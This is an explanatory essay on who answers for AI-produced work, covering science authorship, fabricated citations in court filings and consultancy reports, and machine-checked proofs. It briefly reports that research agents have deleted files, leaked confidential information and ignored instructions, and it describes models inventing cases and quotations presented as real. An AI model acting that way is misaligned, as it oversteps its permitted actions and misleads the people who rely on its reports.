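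Earp and colleagues prefer that every manuscript include a short declaration that the authors used no generative AI, used it only for copy-editing, or used it more substantially, in which case they describe how. The proposal would require prompts only when readers need them to assess the research, for example when a model analysed the data. Authors would also have to explain how they meet the authorship criteria, and journals would treat a false explanation as misconduct. The proposal gives journals a larger role in deciding credit than Schuklenk's commentary did. Like the kernel's tag, the declaration depends on people telling the truth, but a journal that discovers a lie can retract the paper.

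### Papers that nobody qualifies to sign

If an AI agent does nearly all the research and a person makes only minor suggestions, current rules may leave the paper without an eligible author. Resnik and colleagues would prevent this by requiring people to contribute more from the beginning. If it is too late for that, someone could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment.

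An audit is valuable whether or not it makes someone an author. But if the AI's finding is sound and well tested, extra work done mainly to qualify someone for the byline wastes time and could exaggerate that person's part in the discovery.

Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, proposes a new type of article for AI-generated research, the Research-Discovery Report. Ryan argues that a scholar who submits such research under their own name makes a false or very misleading claim, even if they disclose the AI use, because they did not do the research. The scholar would instead be the author of a report about what the AI produced, which would include the prompts, name the models and describe the method. The scholar would check the references and whatever else is easy to check, and respond to reviewers. Ryan expects some scholars to become especially skilled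 at getting good research out of models, and thinks they should get credit for that.

This gives the scholar credit for work they did. It works less well for accountability, because serious mistakes are often in the parts that are hard to check. A scholar might confirm that every reference exists without noticing that the central argument fails. The report could still be useful if it listed the claims nobody had verified, so that readers could treat them as leads to follow up. Researchers may also avoid the new category if hiring committees value it less than an ordinary article.

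### Three duties for people who use research agents

Resnik and colleagues say scientists who use AI research agents have three duties. The scientists must oversee the agent throughout the project, as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes. They must disclose the agent's name, its version and what it did. They must also be accountable after publication, which includes answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting the record and responding to allegations of misconduct.

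The first duty takes up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save. Resnik and colleagues accept this because agents have deleted files, leaked confidential information and ignored instructions. They allow that some routine work, such as screening molecules, may eventually need less supervision. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, however, warns that scientists may pay less attention as their systems become more reliable.

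The third duty is the most controversial because Resnik and colleagues would hold the scientist morally responsible if the agent fabricated data or plagiarised. They concede that this may seem harsh, since universities don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible.

That is a good reason to require the scientist to investigate the problem and correct or retract the paper, but not to blame someone who supervised the agent carefully. A scientist can owe readers a retraction without being guilty of misconduct, much as a payroll firm pays for an obscure fault. US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct when a researcher was reckless. Resnik and colleagues argue that publishing an AI system's work without reviewing it would be reckless, but they want clearer guidance on how recklessness differs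 from negligence when using AI.

### Credit and identifiers for AI systems

Ross King, who led the development of a robot scientist called Adam, thinks AI systems can deserve credit. In the 2000s Adam formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast, chose experiments to test them, carried them out with laboratory robots and interpreted the results. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously in this way. He argues that credit should follow causal intellectual contribution and is distinct from legal responsibility.

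In *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, Moruzzi (2026) rejects that separation for authorship under copyright law. Moruzzi argues that an author must act intentionally, control the work and express something through it, and can therefore be called to account for it. The artist Andy Goldsworthy covered a gallery wall in wet clay, which cracked as it dried. A dry lake bed cracks the same way, but only Goldsworthy can explain why he chose that clay and that place. Moruzzi treats the law's requirement of a human author as a stand-in for these capacities.

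King and Moruzzi can both be right, because making a discovery is different from authoring a work. Adam can have identified what a gene does even if it can't defend the finding in a seminar. Leaving Adam out would misinform readers about how the discovery was made, and might credit its operators with a hypothesis they never had. But a sentence in the methods section can explain Adam's role without adding it to the byline, and Adam has no use for the prizes and promotions that follow from one.

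The byline also affects how people compare human researchers. Hurshman and colleagues point out that Smith and Jones did the same amount of work, but Smith appears last on her paper, behind the AI model Charlie, while Jones appears as the sole author of hers. They see this as a practical reason to list the model in the position its contribution would have earned. Universities could instead read the contribution statements and stop treating sole authorship as proof that someone worked alone.

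*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that AI systems can't be authors, but proposes tracking the provenance of each idea and result so that software can assign fractions of the credit. It warns that without such a record, credit and money may end up unfairly concentrated. The tracking would be useful, but the fractions would be partly arbitrary. If one agent proposed a hypothesis and another devised the only test that could confirm it, removing either contribution would have prevented the discovery, so by that measure each agent contributed 100%. Software could give them half each, but that split would be a convention because the records wouldn't determine it.

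In an experiment called Project Rachel, an AI identity has already published more than a dozen papers, collected citations and received an invitation to review for a journal. In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) propose giving every AI scientist a public identifier modelled on ORCID, which assigns each human researcher a unique number. Each record would name the underlying model and version and link to the ORCID number of at least one human operator, who would have to authorise it. A journal could then trace a paper containing fabricated data to that operator. Vidal and Monperrus leave open whether AI systems should be authors, but say that journals need such identifiers to enforce whatever policy they choose.

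Resnik and colleagues also suggest identifiers, but compare them to the serial number on an electron microscope. The identifiers would help researchers find out whether a system tends to make a particular kind of error, and would not imply authorship. Updates make this harder, because an agent may behave differently after its developer changes the model. Under Vidal and Monperrus's proposal, the operator would decide whether an updated agent needs a new identifier, so two papers that list the same agent identifier could come from quite different systems. Journals would need to record the model's version with each paper.

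An identifier would help a journal find the operator of a registered AI scientist, but someone who wants to pass off the AI's work as their own can choose not to register it. The identifier also doesn't show that the operator read the paper. If a registered AI scientist had published the payroll study, readers would know to ask the operator about the wrong 4%, but the operator might not be able to answer without asking the AI.

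## Invented references in court filings and consultancy reports

A journal that discovers a false paper can do little to its authors beyond retracting it. Courts can fine or suspend a lawyer who signs a false filing, and a client can demand its money back from a consultancy. Both professions have had trouble with AI "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), especially references to cases, books and articles that do not exist.

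### Three court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Roberto Mata sued an airline over an injury on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's request to dismiss the case. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the New York federal court hearing it, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the reply, without checking it. It cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the cases, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order*, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role".

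The High Court's *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is the main English ruling on invented references. Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed a decision about his case. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted and signed legal grounds that misstated the law and cited five non-existent cases. When the council's solicitor asked about the cases, Forey drafted a reply calling them "cosmetic errors", and the solicitor who had hired her approved it. She denied using AI, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In the judges' view, she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to prison. They did not start contempt proceedings, partly because such a hearing could not easily settle the facts.

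The leading American ruling of 2026 is *LNU v. Blanche*, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It arose from a family's asylum appeal ("LNU" stands for "last name unknown"). At the California firm representing them, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. Mike Singh Sethi signed the opening brief, which cited two non-existent cases and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. No licensed lawyer had read the cases. William Rounds, who was to argue the appeal, noticed some of the errors, and Sethi asked the court to correct them as "typographical". One correction replaced "Lay v. Holder" with the real *Lai v. Holder*, which did not support the argument. At the hearing Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

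| | Who produced the false text | Who signed | Sanction | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | ChatGPT, at Schwartz's request | LoDuca | $5,000 from the two lawyers and their firm jointly, plus letters to the client and to the judges named as authors of the fake decisions | Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, which requires a reasonable inquiry before signing |
| *Ayinde* | Unknown | Forey | £2,000 each from Forey and the law centre that hired her, and referral to the regulators | The court's power to make lawyers pay costs that their misconduct or negligence caused |
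| *LNU* | Probably an AI tool that the graduates used against firm policy | Sethi | $2,500 each from Sethi and Rounds, and a six-month suspension from that court | The duty to cite real authorities, and California's rules on competence, diligence and candour |

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has kept a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases* since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November that the list had reached 2,334 cases. By its own definition, the list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, so it cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinated material.

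Many of the list's 2,334 entries concern people who are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the October version and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the lawyers' entries, only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and in 466 the tool was unidentified or the court had only implied that one was used.

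The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by the time Robert wrote. Charlotin mostly credits better models and does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The latest figures may rise as more decisions come to light. The Ninth Circuit also warned about lawyers citing a real case for a point it does not support. It thought these errors might do more damage in the long run because they are harder to spot. A model that stops inventing cases can still misdescribe real ones, and a lawyer who checks only that each case exists will miss the error.

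### Why "the tool made it up" failed

The Ninth Circuit held that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not while researching or drafting. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter where a false citation came from. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, a Nebraska lawyer admitted citing two fictitious cases but denied that AI had written that part of the brief. The state's supreme court struck out the citations and referred the lawyer for possible discipline without ever establishing where they came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

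The rule easily meets Watson's fairness condition for sanctions, mainly because the check is so simple. The High Court pointed out that Forey could have searched the National Archives' website, which is free. One search usually exposes an invented case, so it is much easier to catch than an obscure rounding fault, which weeks of careful testing can miss.

Ignorance was a better excuse in 2023, when few lawyers knew that ChatGPT could invent a case. Even then, Castel's finding of bad faith rested largely on what Schwartz and LoDuca did after others questioned the citations. By 2026, a judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) had written that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

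Forey's lawyers also argued that the legal principles were sound and other cases supported them, so the fake citations were like the wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The High Court replied that this "entirely misses the point". A judge uses a citation to check what the lawyer says about the law, so a false one leaves the judge to do the research or take the claim on trust.

Still, a client can win despite a bad brief, as the family in *LNU* did on appeal. In another case, however, a New York federal judge ended the case over a lawyer's false AI citations, and in October 2026 ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported. A client who loses a case this way may have a negligence claim against the lawyer, but has to file a second lawsuit to pursue it.

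### Signing a colleague's draft

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. The signature does not guarantee that the argument is right. LoDuca made no real inquiry because he trusted Schwartz. Sethi relied on a firm policy that banned AI and told the graduates to check their own citations.

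The High Court said that a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty to check it as one who relies on a trainee. In a second case covered by the *Ayinde* judgment, the client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research.

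They were gentler with the law centre's paralegal, who had repeatedly asked Forey for copies of the cases and passed everything to the supervising solicitor. The paralegal had also sent the "cosmetic errors" email, but on the solicitor's instructions, and the court found the paralegal not at fault. In Delaware in November 2026, a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach over one brief but fined only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the draft at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Signing the brief determined who was in breach, but the penalty depended more on what each lawyer could have done and how they behaved afterwards.

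The Ninth Circuit told lawyers to "read everything cited in a court filing", whoever or whatever drafted it. If a brief cites 20 cases, confirming that they exist takes perhaps 20 minutes, and no signatory has a good excuse for skipping it. Reading the relevant part of each case, at ten minutes a case, takes more than three hours. A senior lawyer might reasonably leave much of that reading to a qualified colleague who confirms in writing that they have done it, and then personally read the cases that matter most. Sethi could not claim that a qualified colleague had read the cases, because the only people who might have read them were the unlicensed graduates who had put them in.

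In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a made-up case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the passage. People who never open a chatbot can still copy AI mistakes, so even where AI is banned, they need to read the sources they cite.

Judges have begun to expect opposing lawyers to check citations too. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not point out the fake cases. *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (Currier, 2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for similar failures. This duty is weaker because the opposing lawyer did not vouch for the citations. But a lawyer who replies to an argument without looking up its main authority is not serving their own client well.

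### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants rarely face a rule as strict as a court's, so their accountability depends mostly on contracts and reputation. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review independently whether the Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. The framework includes the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations.

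Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* describes how Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted suspicious references in it. A journalist asked the department about them on 22 August. The report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written and a journal article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist. It also contained a fabricated quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to Paoli (2025) in Fortune.

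Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. But at the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the footnotes. They reviewed the results and corrected some mistakes but missed others.

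The letter also said that Deloitte had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department denied this. In correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a senior official wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had "at no point" attributed them to AI. The official asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

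Deloitte supplied a corrected report on 26 September and repaid the instalment, about 22% of the fee. In October its Australian chief executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and took responsibility for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". By December the partner in charge of the report was leaving the firm. The corrected report also needed changes, and the department replaced it in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

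### From the tool to the public

Accountability for the Deloitte report weakened with distance from the contract between the firm and the department. Deloitte was accountable to the department under that contract, and responded with the refund, the corrections and the apology. The staff who formatted the footnotes were accountable to Deloitte. The AI tool could not be held accountable, and Deloitte was unlikely to recover the refund from the tool's supplier because AI providers do not promise accuracy.

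The department was accountable to the public because it had commissioned and published the report. It had paid for expertise it lacked and could not easily have repeated Deloitte's analysis of the code, but it could have looked up the cited books. A librarian checking the references would probably have found the problem before Rudge did. Officials had to answer questions in the Senate, where the finance department admitted that it had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

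Taxpayers had still paid about A$342,000 after the refund. Jobseekers got a corrected report on a system that can cut their income, but they had no contract with Deloitte and no say in whether the corrections were good enough. The scholars were wronged by being credited with work they had not done. Crawford could reasonably object to having her authority used to support claims she never made, and so could the judges whose names ChatGPT put on the invented decisions in *Mata*. Castel ordered the lawyers to write to those judges, which was a modest remedy. Nothing in the published correspondence shows that Deloitte offered the scholars the same.

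Similar cases followed. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reported that another Deloitte report, on a shortage of nurses and doctors, cost a Canadian province more than a million dollars and cited fake studies under real researchers' names. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI after organisations including the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In November Accenture was accused of publishing a research paper with as many as 15 invented citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

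The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (July 2026) covered mistakes in free reports meant to attract consulting work in the Middle East. No client had paid for the reports, so nobody could ask for a refund. Readers who relied on them could do little except trust PwC less, which may be a fitting penalty for reports meant to show off its expertise.

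### Whether disclosing AI use helped

Deloitte's corrected report disclosed the use of AI in its methodology section. An academic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) called this a confession and said nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". But the department had approved that use in advance, and Deloitte did not attribute the errors to it. In the letter listing its changes to the report, Deloitte mentioned no new note about the footnotes. Readers of the corrected report therefore learned about the approved use of AI, but had to rely on the press and released letters to learn about the separate use that went wrong.

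The department demanded repayment because the report fell short of professional standards and because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Earlier disclosure would have resolved only the second complaint, since a report with invented books in it would still have fallen short of professional standards. But if Deloitte had included a note saying "we used AI to complete the footnotes", the department would have known exactly what to check.

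Admitting AI use after someone finds an error in a court filing can reduce the penalty. The Ninth Circuit said Sethi and Rounds might have received lesser sanctions if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in the south, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February for failing to verify an AI-drafted brief and then not being forthcoming about it. It said candour would probably have led to a lighter sanction.

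The Ninth Circuit added that there is "no upside" to denying AI use. That is a little optimistic, because a court often cannot prove a denial false, as *State v. Smith* shows. But a lawyer who denies using AI still has to explain how a non-existent case got into the brief, and Forey's attempts to explain this made her position worse.

*Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs* (adversecounsel, 2026) reports that for the next two years, every lawyer at Sethi's firm must state in each filing whether anyone used AI, name the tool, and certify that the signer personally checked every citation. The certification is more useful than the disclosure, since checking citations would also catch a human's mistakes. Florida courts now have a similar requirement for everyone who submits a filing, who must verify that the authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law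 Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### What the client paid for

A lawyer who signs a brief isn't claiming to have written every word. Junior lawyers have always drafted for senior ones, and the graduates at Sethi's firm went unnamed, which broke no rule. AI drafting therefore raises fewer questions about credit in court than in science, but more about money.

If a lawyer charges £300 an hour and bills ten hours for a brief that took one hour with AI, the client has overpaid by £2,700, however good the brief is. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spent, including time reviewing AI output. With a fixed fee, the client agreed to a price for a result, so the lawyer may keep the benefit of working faster, unless the lawyer promised that a particular person would do the work or the fee was unreasonable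 to begin with.

Paying for expert judgement is different again, because the client is partly paying for an expert to consider the question. Suppose a surveyor reports that a roof is sound without visiting the house, and the roof turns out to be sound. The buyer has lost nothing on the roof, but they paid for a survey that never took place and took a risk they had paid to avoid. Likewise, a client who receives an AI-written report that no expert has assessed has a fair claim to some of the fee back, even if the report is correct. The client has little cause for complaint if experts did the analysis, tested the conclusions and used a model to tidy the prose.

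Outsiders can't easily tell which of these a client has received. Deloitte maintained that its corrections changed none of its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance of the review stood. That may be true, since much of the work concerned computer code and not legal scholarship. But the report still misrepresented its sources, and the department accepted it. If Deloitte could replace the false references without changing any conclusion, either those references had never supported the conclusions or the replacements happened to support them equally well. The department could have found out which by asking Deloitte to show which claim each false reference had supported and what supported that claim now.

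## AI-written proofs and software that the signatory cannot fully check

A lawyer can check in a minute whether a cited case exists, but finding an error in a 111-page proof could take an expert months. AI models can now write such proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. Software has the same problem. Suppose a payroll firm's coding agents write 6,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. One day's output takes 20 hours to review, so a programmer who signs for it that evening can't have read most of it carefully.

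The strongest objection to rules like the Linux kernel's, which make a person accountable for whatever a model wrote, is that the person may lack the time or competence to check the work. In that case, a signature identifies someone to blame but doesn't make errors less likely.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The makers of an ordinary machine usually meet this condition because they designed the rules it follows. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither its makers nor its operator can predict. Blaming the machine makes no sense either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible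 for some of the harm they do.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A dog's owner can't predict whom the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite. Similarly, a manager who releases unread payroll code doesn't know which employees it will underpay, but knows that unread code often contains mistakes. This reply works for careless people, but not for a manager who arranged thorough tests and still missed an obscure fault.

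Another reply is that someone can accept accountability in advance, even if they don't control the outcome. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a high-ranking person could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. The payroll firm's promise of correct wages works the same way. Such promises don't settle who deserves blame, and sometimes nobody does. John Danaher warned in 2016 that people find this hard to accept and may look for a scapegoat.

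### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the blamed person similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling. They made serious mistakes, partly because the engineers who designed the control room had given them a misleading light.

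The person supervising an automated system is sometimes at fault too. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture and found that it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during tests. It was fair to blame Vasquez, but Uber also deserved blame because it had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert while watching a car that mostly drove itself.

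A rule that somebody must sign removes the responsibility gap, but it can turn the signatory into a moral crumple zone. The programmer who must approve 6,000 lines by the evening has no real choice. The director who set that deadline could have slowed the agents down, hired more reviewers or delayed the release, so the director should sign the release. This makes the arrangement fairer, but it doesn't make errors less likely. For that, the firm needs a way to check work that nobody has time to read.

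### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians have an unusually good way to check AI-written proofs. Lean, a free program that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, checks proofs written as computer code. The code contains the definitions, the theorem statement and the steps of the proof. A small core program tests whether the steps follow logically and rejects a proof with a gap. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust this core program and a few basic axioms, but not the person or model that wrote the proof.

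A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, is less worried about bugs in Lean than about somebody mistranslating a theorem into Lean, so that the program verifies a different theorem (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026).

Suppose the payroll firm uses Lean to prove that its rounding routine never pays anyone more than they are owed. The theorem is true and its proof is correct, but the routine is faulty because it rounds wages down. The firm should have proved that the routine pays people what they are owed, rounded to the nearest penny.

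A formal statement can also be true because nothing meets its conditions. "Every Nobel Prize winner in our office tests their code" is true if no one in the office has won a Nobel Prize. Similarly, a theorem about every program that solves some problem is worthless if a mistake in the definitions rules out all such programs.

Reading a theorem's statement is far less work than reading its proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI published 249 pages on 1 August 2026 containing ten results on long-open problems, each with a Lean proof. A specialist who wants to know whether the results are true can read the formal statements and the definitions they use, and let Lean check the proofs. Someone who doesn't know the subject can't do this, because they can't tell whether the definitions are the right ones.

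### The proof that the exponent is 9/4

OpenAI's most striking result of November 2026 concerns how fast a computer can multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the power to about 2.371. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

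Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains how OpenAI settled the value of the exponent. On 2 October it published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. On 24 November it released a 111-page paper proving that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible methods, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the exponent were 2.

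The November proof works by contradiction. The paper shows that if some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists.

Lean has verified the exponent. Maier describes the formal statement as short and readable. It defines a method as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The paper's own theorem also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed over infinite fields without changing the exponent. The paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for matrices of each particular size. The Lean proof doesn't cover that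 result, so saying only that "Lean checked the paper" would mislead readers.

*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check dated 5 December. The auditors rebuilt the 257,771-line formal proof and ran it through two checking programs written in different languages. Both accepted it, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody has to read every line to know that the theorem is true.

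OpenAI describes its collection of AI-written mathematics as "raw research data" and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors, much as a software licence provides software "as is". In October it withdrew three such papers in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. A company can make such corrections even if none of its staff understood the papers.

Explaining a proof is harder. Gasarch points to Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that the Lean formalisation doesn't correspond to the proof in ordinary language. Such a mismatch doesn't cast doubt on a theorem if the formal statement is right. But someone who reads the ordinary-language version to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that Lean never checked. The two versions of the 9/4 proof differ in at least one place. Go Check Yourself found that the ordinary-language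 version relies on companion papers for a step that the Lean version proves itself.

### Who gets credit for a machine-checked theorem

In *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Faisal (2026) reports that the October paper names its author only as "OpenAI". An unreleased internal model wrote the paper. Others have since added to the result, including Amir Shpilka, whose *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) appeared within four weeks.

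| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | Proved that 9/4 is achievable over the complex numbers, then that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field |
| Rafael Pass | Found an independent, constructive proof that 9/4 is achievable |
| Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam | Proved that 9/4 is achievable over every field, and that this type of argument can't reach a lower exponent |
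| Amir Shpilka | Wrote an exposition and gave an explicit algorithm |
| Or Zamir and Ryan Williams | Noticed an important consequence that OpenAI had not pointed out |

Zamir and Williams noticed a consequence that may matter as much as the exponent itself. The paper relies on a minimum size for any network that tests whether the items in a list are all different. Zamir and Williams saw that this also implies a minimum size for ordinary Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logical operations, and that this minimum grows faster than the list size n. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, researchers had sought such a result since the early 1970s, and every earlier bound for problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to n.

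The model deserves recognition for proving the bound, but only in the sense that an accurate history has to mention it. Zamir and Williams deserve credit for seeing what the bound meant. Go Check Yourself then completed some of the remaining work, proving in Lean that any circuit with n inputs and s operations can be converted into a network of at most n + 3s + 2 nodes. The auditors also built a working circuit to make sure the theorem wasn't vacuously true.

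OpenAI can claim credit for building the model and setting it the problem, but hardly for a discovery that none of its staff appear to have noticed. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said researchers don't yet understand how the model arrived at the bound. Readers can tell from a company's name on a paper where to send a correction, but not who, if anyone, could answer a question about the argument.

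In August OpenAI gave an unusually clear account of who had done what on its ten mathematical results, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model found the solutions, using computing that would have cost customers roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then translated each argument into Lean. Readers of that account know not to credit the people with the main ideas.

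A much angrier dispute followed in September over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, had shown that the equations can break down, and that Lean had checked the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and his colleague Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations, according to Scientific American.

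Lean can't help settle this, because it checks whether a proof is valid and doesn't record where the idea came from. The evidence would have to come from emails, dated drafts and the mathematicians' instructions to the agents. If Buckmaster is right, he and Alpöge deserve credit for the influence of their method even if they wrote none of the proof. Someone who publishes a machine-checked proof therefore has a reason to keep such records, even though nobody needs them to trust the theorem.

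### Testing whether authors understand their papers

Theoretical computer scientists have responded by testing whether authors can answer for their work, which many journals require of authors but rarely check. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, adopted new rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. Authors who do this may be unable to answer basic questions after a talk, which defeats much of the purpose of a conference.

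The organisers also feared receiving too many papers. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665.

STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions. All authors must be human, must give their names, and are "fully responsible" for the contents. The papers are public, partly so that reviewers can use AI to examine them without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use AI but must disclose anything beyond minor editing. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work.

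STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to appear on screen. The presenter may use AI to prepare the slides but not to generate the presentation. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

That last rule could be unfair. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports the video as a check that at least one author understands the paper, but raises the concern that it will hurt people who aren't native speakers of English. A reviewer should be able to reject a paper whose author can't explain its main idea, but hesitant English isn't evidence that the author can't explain it.

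The test is also fairly easy to prepare for. Nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why the third step works, and the presenter's co-authors may understand none of the paper. Watching every video would take the committee's 99 members about seven hours each, at 25 minutes a video. A live interview for every paper would test understanding better but would be much harder to organise.

Lean can verify a theorem even when nobody understands the proof, whereas the video shows that an author can explain the proof, which may still be wrong. STOC couldn't accept the 9/4 paper as it stands, because "OpenAI" isn't a human author. Someone at the company would have to sign it, explain it on camera, and make its first 10 to 12 pages clear enough for a broad audience of theorists.

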